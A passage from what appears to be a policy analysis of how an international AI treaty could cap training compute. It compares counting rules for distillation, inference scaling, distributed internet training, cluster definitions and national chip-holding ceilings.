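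Counting the old teacher's compute would close the gap, but with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would also make any new model illegal if its teacher had exceeded the cap, however small or specialised the new model was. The treaty would then need many more exemptions for harmless products.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would generally exempt models and data that were already openly available, except for a developer's own recent releases. Without that exception, a company could release a teacher model and claim the exemption for it a month later. The exemption makes sense in ordinary regulation, which aims to measure what each developer has added, but it is less suitable for a treaty meant to keep anyone from reaching a dangerous level, because a public teacher model brings every developer closer to that level.

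A treaty could set a date after which no new model would qualify for the exemption. It would still have to accept teacher models released before then, and those models would be better the longer governments took to agree.

### Tracing where the data came from

The argument for counting broadly is that developers will otherwise move their computation to wherever it isn't counted. In the worked example, a definition limited to the student's own training misses more than 97% of the computation done specifically for that student. Under that definition, a developer near its cap could have an existing model improve its training data, with little of the added computation counting toward the cap.

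Nobody can reliably read this history from the data itself. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. Their example is UltraFeedback, a collection of graded answers that drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that had not disclosed their training compute. Even a developer who knows which model was the teacher can't tell from a finished answer whether it was the teacher's first attempt or its hundredth. And if the teacher ran on another company's chips, the developer's own hardware records don't include the compute it used.

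Aguirre's method would face these problems on the largest scale, because it has no rule for partial influence. If a collection of web pages includes articles written by a chatbot, a strict reading of the method would add all of that chatbot's training compute to the total, and perhaps that of earlier models too. The tracing stops where a person made a significant change, but someone would have to decide what counts as significant across trillions of words. Rough estimates might be good enough under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but if the cap were a thousand times lower, a few unnoticed chatbot articles could put a model over the legal limit.

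To keep the task manageable, one proposal would trace computation back only to September 2021 and exempt any data that provably existed before then. Older books and archives would need no further checks, but models also need recent text, which includes most AI writing.

Erben and colleagues would instead let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of the training compute, unless regulators ask for it. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. Such margins do little harm when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. However, Tülu's answer-grading step used far less than 20%, and the most productive kinds of post-training might also be small enough to go untracked.

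Another approach is to adapt a rule from START, which counted a missile as fully loaded whatever its owner said. A compute treaty could count each token without a credible record as if a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B had written it, at about 8 × 10^11 FLOP. A little over 1.2 trillion undocumented tokens would then use up the entire cap of 10^24 FLOP, so developers would have a strong reason to keep records. But the rule would also apply to human writing collected from the web, much of which comes with no proof of who wrote it, and a dishonest developer could forge the records.

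Inspectors would be more likely to catch data generation while it is happening. Generating text with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP would occupy 1,000 H100s for about a month, even at the optimistic speeds Scher and colleagues assume. In a declared facility, records of chip activity and where the output went could link a teacher model to its student. That would let inspectors include private synthetic data in the count without having to recognise it later. The records would not reveal data generated before the agreement or on undeclared chips. For those sources, a treaty would probably have to rely on approving or refusing individual runs.

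## Inference-time compute as a substitute for training

A developer can obey every rule about training and still get better answers by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not count this computation towards its cap on training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook, calls the practice test-time scaling. Its main forms are longer reasoning, repeated attempts, search and checking.

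### How extra computation improves an answer

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces. If it writes out intermediate steps before answering, it does more arithmetic, and later steps can build on earlier ones or correct them. OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model of this kind, in late 2024. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), an ordinary model would have needed about ten times as much training compute to match such models on some science and mathematics tests. But in the public test results that Ruiloba Portilla analysed, scores levelled off as reasoning got longer, and the runs with the most tokens usually did not score highest.

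Repeated attempts raise the chance that a model solves a problem at least once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 14 independent attempts give about an even chance, and 100 give a 99% chance. The correct attempt then has to be identified. For computer code or a formal proof, software can do this with little compute. For most other work, another model has to judge, and it may pick a wrong answer that looks right. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical analysis, found that extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training when the judge is good and the task is fairly easy, but that this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

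Search saves computation by scoring partial answers. The model generates several possible next steps, a scoring program rates them, and most of the computation goes to the promising ones. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, whose playing strength on the Elo scale used for chess and Go was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Search stops helping when the scores are unreliable or when the model never generates the right step.

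A team of agents is a group of model copies that divide a task, work on the parts at the same time and check one another's results. This helps most when the parts are independent, and less when each step has to wait for the one before or when all the copies make the same mistake. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, did not measure methods that delegate parts of a task, partly because there was too little data.

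### The trade-off curve

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per answer on the vertical axis, the combinations that produce the same test score form a curve shaped roughly like an L. Around the bend, a developer can make up for less training with more inference, but this no longer works on the vertical arm. A run cap is a vertical line on this graph, and developers can reach any score whose curve crosses the line or lies to its left.

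Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far developers could move along these curves with the models of 2023.

| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Tasks that break down into steps | 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Code and formal proofs, where checking is cheap | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

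They had little confidence in the largest figures because they had extended their model over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics test, more attempts eventually stopped helping.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a small model that used extra inference with one about 14 times larger, at equal total compute. They tested both on 500 high-school competition math problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty. The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems. On the hardest ones, extra inference barely helped, and the larger model did better.

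The result also depended on how heavily people would use the model. A larger model costs more to train and more to run. Snell and colleagues calculated how much a small model could multiply its inference before its total compute exceeded that of a model *M* times larger:

*M* + 3(*M* − 1) × (training tokens ÷ tokens generated in use)

For a model 14 times larger, this is about 258-fold if the models generate 0.16 tokens in use for every training token, but only 16-fold if they generate 22, so heavy use favours training the larger model.

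A cap on training runs changes this calculation because it makes the larger model illegal. A developer who wants that model's abilities will pay for extra inference even if it is an inefficient substitute for training, so the cap's effectiveness depends mainly on the point at which extra inference stops helping.

More recent experiments have found both large gains and clear limits. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model using a well-chosen search method beat a 405-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best method depended heavily on the model, the scoring program and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty tested eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems. No method was best in every case, but the best result for each type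 of model kept improving as the compute budget grew.

Ruiloba Portilla's 2026 analysis covered many more models. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens across the whole test to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a 25-fold difference, although the token counts differ only about 14-fold. Both ratios fit the 2023 estimate for most language tasks. The difference in inference FLOP would probably be smaller, since a smaller model uses less compute per token. The data were thin, and the training compute of most closed models was an estimate.

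Models with more training compute scored higher at every level of inference compute in this analysis. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) offers a possible reason to expect limits to persist. If inference compute simply multiplies the effect of training compute, it should have the same diminishing returns.

Developers can also prepare for a cap by changing the models they train. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that when a model will make many attempts at each question, it is best to train a smaller model on more data than is standard. Each attempt then takes less compute. If a developer spent its whole training allowance this way, it could substitute inference for training with less compute than estimates based on ordinary models suggest.

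### Tasks that gain much and tasks that gain little

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made of questions most people find easy, shows that extra reasoning can help much more with some kinds of questions than with others. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and the strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four correctly four times in a row. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about images.

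A little reasoning can provide most of the benefit. A smaller Google model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 8.0% overall without reasoning and 44.7% at high effort. Low effort produced 78% of that improvement. Extra reasoning mostly made the models more consistent, since they could already answer nearly every group's questions at least some of the time.

Repeated attempts help little when a model misreads an image the same way each time. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, models solved an average of 16% of counting problems when given three tries. On 62% of these problems, all eight models initially tested failed every try.

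Harder tasks may also favour models with more training. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, one of which took about nine times as much compute to train as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more.

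This unevenness is only partly reassuring for a treaty. Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking and chip design as important tasks where checking an answer might take little effort, so making many attempts could help. A capped model might become much better at finding security flaws even if it remained poor at counting objects in photographs.

### How many answers a stock of chips can supply

Suppose a treaty lowers its cap on training runs from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, and a developer compensates by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute per answer. How many answers could the developer still supply?

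Under the old cap, the developer could train a model with 300 billion parameters on about 5.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of two FLOP per parameter per token, an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 6 × 10^14 FLOP. At the optimistic speeds that Scher and colleagues assume for training, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, enough for 14 billion answers. The table shows how many answers of the same quality the developer could supply under the new cap. It also covers long tasks of a million tokens each, such as a substantial piece of programming.

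| Inference per answer, compared with the old model | Answers per day | Long tasks per day |
|---|---|---|
| Same, under the old cap | 14 billion | 14 million |
| 10-fold | 1.4 billion | 1.4 million |
| 25-fold | 570 million | 570,000 |
| 100-fold | 140 million | 140,000 |

Real chips would complete fewer tasks, because they often wait for data from memory when generating text. Even at a tenth of these speeds, the developer could complete 14,000 long tasks a day at the 100-fold rate. If 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, each task would cost around $60, or $600 at the slower speed. A government or a research laboratory could easily afford these prices, though they would be high for a chatbot.

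The lower cap therefore reduces how widely a developer can offer an ability, but may not remove the ability. The developer would need one million to ten million H100-equivalents to supply as many answers as before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about two years and a hundredfold increase a little over four.

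Under a run cap, countries thus compete on total chips. Two countries under the same cap can train similar models, but the one with ten times as many chips can generate ten times as many answers or use ten times as much compute on each. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* calculates that a developer free to choose would often divide its compute fairly evenly between training and inference. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest run allowed under a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes less than three hours, so nearly all of the chips' remaining time could go to inference.

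The developer would still have to take those chips away from other work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A company that spends 100 times the usual compute on an answer therefore has less left to serve its customers. A government that wants a particular result may care less about this.

### Ord's argument and the replies

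Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that inference scaling complicates any policy based on training compute. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference. He expects the danger to appear first in a few important tasks, where someone might be willing to spend 100,000 times the usual amount.

A large company could afford even the 10,000-fold case. A training run of 10^24 FLOP is enough for a model with 100 billion parameters. At that multiple, a 1,000-token answer from such a model would take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, and the 100,000 chips in the example could supply about four million of these answers a day.

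Ord also sees some advantages. If a model needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, so a new model would have less effect on the world when it first appeared. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments some time to respond. Stealing a model would also be less worthwhile, because the thief would still have to pay for the inference. But a thief who needed only a few answers, for example about making a weapon, could afford that inference.

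Developers can spread inference across many smaller data centres, so inspectors who watch only the largest sites would learn less. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the original version of Ord's paper, predicted that inference scaling would make freely downloadable models less important. Eight months later, Ord wrote that it would make them only "somewhat" less important.

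Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. Extra inference also helps models with more training, so the most capable systems will probably still be the ones with large training runs. The gains from extra inference plateau with current methods, although developers keep finding ways to raise the plateau. OpenAI's o3, for example, could use 10,000 times as much inference compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

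Ruiloba Portilla thinks the plateaus weaken Ord's argument, since returns diminished in every period the analysis covered. The two roughly agree about the exchange rate. If each tenfold reduction in training requires 25 times as much inference, Ord's thousandfold gap would take about 16,000 times as much inference, not far from his figure of 10,000. They disagree about whether inference can replace training over that large a range. The analysis offers evidence that longer reasoning usually can't, but it did not cover making repeated attempts and selecting among them, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the greatest range. It also found that the amount of reasoning a model can use productively has generally grown over time.

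One response is to set a lower cap on training runs, leaving a margin for inference. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, 100 times as much inference compute is equivalent to about 27 times as much training compute. A model trained at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP leaves much less margin. Grok 4 used half that much, and with 100 times as much inference compute it might perform like a model trained with 27 times its training compute.

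Ord suggests two other adjustments for laws that use thresholds to select models for scrutiny. Regulators could set a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or they could test what models can do with a large inference budget. The second approach measures the danger more directly, but only after training, when it is too late to prohibit the training run.

### A limit on running speed

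Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would restrict inference itself. Keep the Future Human defines a system's speed as the computation used to produce an output divided by the time since the previous output. The chips' remote governor could enforce the limit through each chip's list of permitted connections, or by licensing only a fixed number of operations at a time.

Parallel copies count as separate systems only if they cannot influence one another. If a million copies answer a million unrelated users, no copy can change another's answer, so each counts separately and a company may run as many as its chips allow. If the same copies all attempt one problem and software selects the best answer, any attempt could have changed the result, so their speeds are added together. The same applies to agents that exchange work.

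At 100 tokens per second, one copy of the 300-billion-parameter model uses about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the limit would allow about 1.7 million copies to work together as one system. The limit may be low enough to prevent a superintelligence that thinks far faster than people can follow, but it would still allow the copies to work as a very large team of researchers.

Even a much lower speed limit would do little to stop developers from substituting inference for training, because they can wait longer for an answer. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s running the 100-billion-parameter model could do the computation for Ord's example of an answer with 10,000 times as much inference in about two minutes, if the extra inference consisted of parallel attempts. A million-token task with the same multiplier would take about a day and a half. Aguirre's separate cap on total compute would not stop either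 task, since each uses only a tiny fraction of the 10^27 FLOP allowed.

Limits are also harder to enforce on parallel attempts than on training. Copies of a model working on the same problem don't need fast connections, because they can work alone and send back a few pages of text. A developer could run them in ten data centres and compare the results on a laptop. The definition in Keep the Future Human would count all ten sites as one system, but limits on which chips may connect would not reveal that they were working together.

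Another difficulty is that Aguirre's method stops tracing computation where people make significant changes. A company could run many systems, each just below the limit, and employ 1,000 people to read their results and write new instructions. The work would then move at closer to human speed, which is much of what Aguirre wants, but the company could still use an enormous amount of inference on one project.

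### Fewer chips or controls on inference

A tighter stock ceiling reduces the total amount of inference without requiring inspectors to know what users ask. A country with half as many chips can supply half as many answers at the same computation per answer. But it can still concentrate its chips on the tasks it cares about most. At the speeds assumed above, about 700 H100-equivalents, fewer than any realistic national ceiling would allow, could complete 1,000 long tasks a day at the 100-fold rate.

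The ceiling would also have to account for improvements in how efficiently chips run models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A ceiling measured in H100-equivalents would miss much of that growth.

Direct controls on inference could be more precise. A treaty could limit how many attempts a model makes at one question, or how much computation each customer may buy. Scher and colleagues chose not to include such controls because they would be more invasive than controls on training. The chips' activity can look much the same whether a model makes 100 attempts at one question or answers 100 users once each. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to read the questions or trace where the answers went. A quota for each customer would reveal less, but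 the provider would have to verify identities to stop customers from evading the quota with several accounts.

MIRI's draft therefore relies on stopping training before anyone has a model that is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues accept that if such a model already existed, governments would also have to control inference. They think their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but they cite reasoning models as an early sign that this could change.

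Delay in adopting the run cap matters because models already trained with more compute than it allows would stay in use. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the best downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer substituting inference for training could start with a downloadable model that exceeds the cap, so the margin the cap leaves for extra inference would not apply.

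## Cluster limits and training spread over many sites

Developers can easily spread inference over many small sites, but training is harder to divide because the chips have to keep sharing their results. A cluster limit relies on this difficulty, since it limits the size of a practical training run only if small clusters in different cities cannot usefully train a model together. Since 2023, however, researchers have become much better at distributed training, in which distant sites train one model together. The largest known run over the public internet has used about half the compute that MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

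### Why training needs fast connections

At each training step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every parameter to reduce the model's errors. In large runs, many groups of chips usually each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way before the next step.

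A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so the groups exchange a lot of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days. The run would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

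Distance also adds delays. Chips may update one another several times a second, and signals in optical fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. All the groups also have to wait for the slowest one. Data centres keep these delays short by connecting the chips directly with fast cables.

### Working alone for many steps

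*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the groups communicate much less often. Each group starts with the same model and trains its own copy on its own data for perhaps 100 steps without contacting the others. It then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The groups average these changes and use the result to update a shared model, carrying over some of the momentum from earlier rounds. Each group then copies the updated model and begins again. In the paper's experiments, eight groups did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

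In the original method, the groups still exchange the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the parameters into portions and synchronises them at different times, while the chips continue training. This reduces the peak connection speed needed as well as the total data. Developers can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained a model of that name by sending only the largest changes, in a very short number format, and saving the rest for later rounds. This reduced the data in each exchange more than 146-fold.

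*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the connection speeds that a model with 405 billion parameters would need. The table gives the results in gigabits (billions of bits) per second.

| How often the groups combine results | Speed needed to keep chips computing 50% of the time | Speed needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
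| Every step | 126.5 Gbit/s | 323.8 Gbit/s |
| Every 10 steps | 19.3 Gbit/s | 184.2 Gbit/s |
| Every 100 steps | 2.0 Gbit/s | 33.9 Gbit/s |
| Every 300 steps | 0.7 Gbit/s | 13.3 Gbit/s |

### What the separation costs

While the groups work separately, their copies of the model diverge, and the combined model usually learns a little less from the same amount of computation. Charles and colleagues found that with eight groups, prediction error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two groups, the larger model's error was slightly lower than in ordinary training.

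Even a small difference in error can take a lot of compute to make up, because error falls slowly as developers add compute. Under the paper's scaling law, making up the 1.1% would take about a quarter more compute. Epoch AI used the same research to estimate a somewhat larger compute penalty, 1.5-fold for eight groups. It then extrapolated to about sixfold for 10,000 groups, far beyond the eight used in the experiments.

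If the sixfold estimate is right, a distributed run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that a data centre could train with about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. This is a substantial handicap, but developers would make up the difference in less than two years if algorithms improved threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites.

Large companies have their own reasons to improve these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which groups of chips no longer wait for one another. A central program combines whatever results have arrived, and a group that breaks down can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for training split among eight independent groups. In tests on models of up to nine billion parameters,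 the system matched the quality of ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It can also combine different generations of chips and use spare ones at distant sites.

A treaty could restrict further research on such methods, since the draft by Scher and colleagues covers research that would endanger verification. But it could not withdraw methods already published.

### The largest models trained over the internet

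The table lists four models trained over the internet. The FLOP totals follow the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Total FLOP | Who could contribute chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
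| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone with suitable hardware |

All four runs exceeded 10^22 FLOP, so each would have needed approval under MIRI's draft.

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, about 17 of them at a time. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then took about 70 seconds to exchange results, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1.

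Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in data centres on nearly twice as many tokens. It did somewhat worse than the Meta model on several other tests. So distributed training can produce a respectable model, but LLaMA-2 was three years old by then. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

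*Agora* (2026) describes a different method, which was used to train Pluralis-8B. Each participant held only one part of the model and passed intermediate results to the next, so people could join with consumer graphics cards that were too small to hold the whole model. About 330 machines took part over 40 days and achieved 63% of the efficiency of H100s in one data centre.

Another 2026 project, Orion-100B, trained a model with 100 billion parameters. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced. The model has more parameters than any in the table, but the run used only 48 A100 chips. Even at full speed, those chips would have needed about a year to match Covenant-72B's total FLOP.

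### How far open networks could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs distributed over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest ordinary runs. The compute used in these distributed runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, distributed training would catch up in about five and a half years.

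Epoch AI doubts that the networks can attract enough chips to keep growing that fast. It compares them with Folding@home, where volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, that network could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A more generous comparison is the Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy AI chips that could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that distributed networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

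This is more reassuring for some treaties than for others. A run on the scale of Folding@home would use a fiftieth of the compute allowed under Aguirre's cap, but 20 times the amount allowed under MIRI's. Covenant-72B used about half of what MIRI's cap allows.

These comparisons also apply only to networks that recruit volunteers or pay strangers for the use of their chips. Such networks have to advertise, so governments can find them fairly easily. A company or government that already owned enough chips could train across its own sites without recruiting anyone.

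### The parts of a cluster definition

The draft by Scher and colleagues groups chips into clusters by location, connection speed and shared work. It then uses a cluster's computing speed and memory to determine whether it is large enough that the owner must declare it.

| Test | Form of splitting it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing speed above 16 H100-equivalents | Replacing a few fast chips with many slow ones | Says nothing about other sites |
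| Same physical location | Dividing the chips in one building into separate machines | Stops at the edge of the site |
| Connections totalling more than 25 Gbit/s | Joining separate buildings with fast cables | Low-communication training can use slower links |
| Work on a shared task over a network | Training jointly at any distance or connection speed | Inspectors have to discover the cooperation |
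| Total memory above 1,280 gigabytes | Keeping a full copy of a large model at each small site | Less effective when sites divide the model |

The location test applies even if no cables connect the machines. Three eight-H100 servers in the same building form a cluster. This is sensible because the owner could connect them quickly after an inspector left.

The connection test is most useful when applied to large companies that link their data centres. Transformer quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies for this purpose. Each site would already be far above the 16-chip limit, but an agreement with stricter rules for larger clusters would need to count the linked sites together.

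MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. This limit separates ordinary training from ordinary internet use quite well, but it does not catch low-communication training. Lidin and colleagues measured Covenant-72B's performance with each participant limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. Twenty such connections combined have less than 25 Gbit/s of bandwidth. A limit low enough to catch these connections would also cover many homes and offices.

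The computing-speed test would have caught these participants anyway, because each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together are slightly faster than 16 H100s.

Legally, the test of shared work covers every kind of distributed training, and the draft also forbids owners from breaking up an existing cluster to escape the definition. But an inspector at a small site would see a few chips and an ordinary internet connection, and the owner could deny any link with other sites. It is also unclear who should declare a cluster on an open network with 70 contributors and no single owner.

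MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which summarises Rahman's research, reports that undeclared small sites could together exceed the run cap, and that a memory test would make this much more expensive. MIRI therefore added the test to its definition.

Memory matters because in most distributed runs every site holds the whole model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out that the smallest site's memory then limits the model's size. The test has less effect on methods such as Pluralis-8B's, in which no site holds the whole model. But with those methods the sites must pass results to one another within every step, and Pluralis-8B's training was more than a third less efficient than in a data centre.

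### A register behind the limit

All five tests help inspectors classify chips they have already found, but are much less useful for finding them. Distributed training reduces the number of chips at each site, but not the total a developer needs. If anything, the developer needs more chips to make up for the lost efficiency. A cluster limit therefore needs a chip register, so that inspectors can notice missing chips without first working out how someone has connected them.

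The register in MIRI's draft covers chips in declared clusters but not smaller holdings, for which governments need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues considered registering every sale of a chip as powerful as an H100, but decided against it because they expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the larger clusters, and because whistleblowers could report new ones.

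That may be enough to stop a hobbyist from building a slightly oversized cluster. It seems less effective against distributed training, because an undeclared network would consist of small holdings. Registering individual chips would burden more owners, but it would close the gap more directly than adjusting the definition of a cluster again.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends chip tracking alongside limits on speed and memory. It also recommends forensic accounting, which searches financial records for suspicious patterns, and protection for whistleblowers. These measures should work better against larger networks, because each additional site involves more purchases and more people who might report it.

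### Is the problem still small?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears about distributed training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and could share that information to catch anyone splitting a run among several providers. Chips are scarce, and a secret network of data centres would be expensive and need conspicuous fibre connections.

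Most of this argument still holds for frontier training, although the point about fibre is now weaker. When the article appeared, the largest DiLoCo-trained model it could cite had 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since shown that a much larger model can be trained over ordinary internet connections.

The argument from concentrated ownership is much weaker for a low run cap. Even if a run of 10^24 FLOP cost several times the usual million dollars or so, far more than a dozen organisations could afford it. Concentrated ownership therefore protects Aguirre's cap much better than MIRI's. It also supports the case for a register, because watching a dozen companies works only if governments know how many chips those companies have bought and where the chips went.

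Heim and Pilz's view could also become outdated if developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Many machines can generate attempts at a problem using a slightly old copy of the model, then send back only the text. When the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with distributed reinforcement learning, the machines generating text used four times as much compute as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI. The group's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* expects much of the compute in very large future projects to go to this kind of work and to synthetic data, which developers can divide more easily than pre-training.

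The researcher Ege Erdil cautioned in the Transformer article that reinforcement learning was still poorly understood. But if its share of training keeps growing, a cluster limit will restrain less of the computation that makes models more capable, and the total number of chips will matter more.

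## Ceilings on total chip holdings

A ceiling on total holdings counts all of a holder's chips, wherever they are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Two of them, MIRI's draft and the Pause Button, would allow limits on chip production, but the comparison lists no ceiling on holdings. The closest real example is a US export rule from January 2025, which the government has since withdrawn.

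### One budget for every use

At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a million H100-equivalents perform about 3.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Their owner can divide that total in any way but cannot exceed it, so a developer who uses more computation for long reasoning, synthetic data or failed experiments has less for everything else. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, for example, uses as much computation as 1.7 trillion chatbot answers of 1,000 tokens each from a model with 300 billion parameters.

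A ceiling on total chip holdings avoids many of the disputes about how to count training computation. With a cap on training runs, regulators have to decide whether a student model's total includes the computation its teacher used to generate the training data. They can ignore that question under a holdings ceiling, because chips that are generating data cannot train a model at the same time. Splitting a run among several sites doesn't help a developer get around the ceiling either, since the chips at every site count.

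Counting chips also reveals less than inspecting how they are used. Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of their data centres. These agencies might still object to a count, but inspectors could count chips without seeing any code or data.

A country at its ceiling could still benefit from chips abroad by buying synthetic data from a neighbour with spare chips or training on the answers of a foreign chatbot, so the ceiling works best when it covers every country with many chips. A country could also use data generated before the agreement.

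### No limit on what the chips do

The main weakness of a stock ceiling is that it does not restrict how the holder uses the chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that 40% of the computing power devoted to AI in 2025 and 2026 would go to training models for release, and the rest to inference, experiments and other work. If that split is right, a country at its ceiling could multiply its training compute by 2.5 by devoting all its chips to training. The paper assumes a training share of 30% for 2027 and 2028, which would allow more than a threefold increase.

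A holder could also use all its chips to train one model. A year-long training run on a million H100-equivalents would use about 60 times as much compute as training Grok 4 did.

### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide is the best available starting point, but it will soon be out of date. Computing power grew threefold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, faster than the 2.25-fold yearly rate in an earlier forecast that Kumar and Manning used.

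Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips to China, or about 5.5%. China's real computing power could be higher, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad and some smuggled chips may be missing from the count.

The American share is less certain. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) says that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States but gives no figure. If that is still true, the country has more than 10 million chips, at least nine times as many as Epoch AI attributes to China.

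### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before leaving office. The framework aimed to keep the most important computing power in the United States and allied countries while still allowing chip sales to most of the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the country should not "offshore this critical technology".

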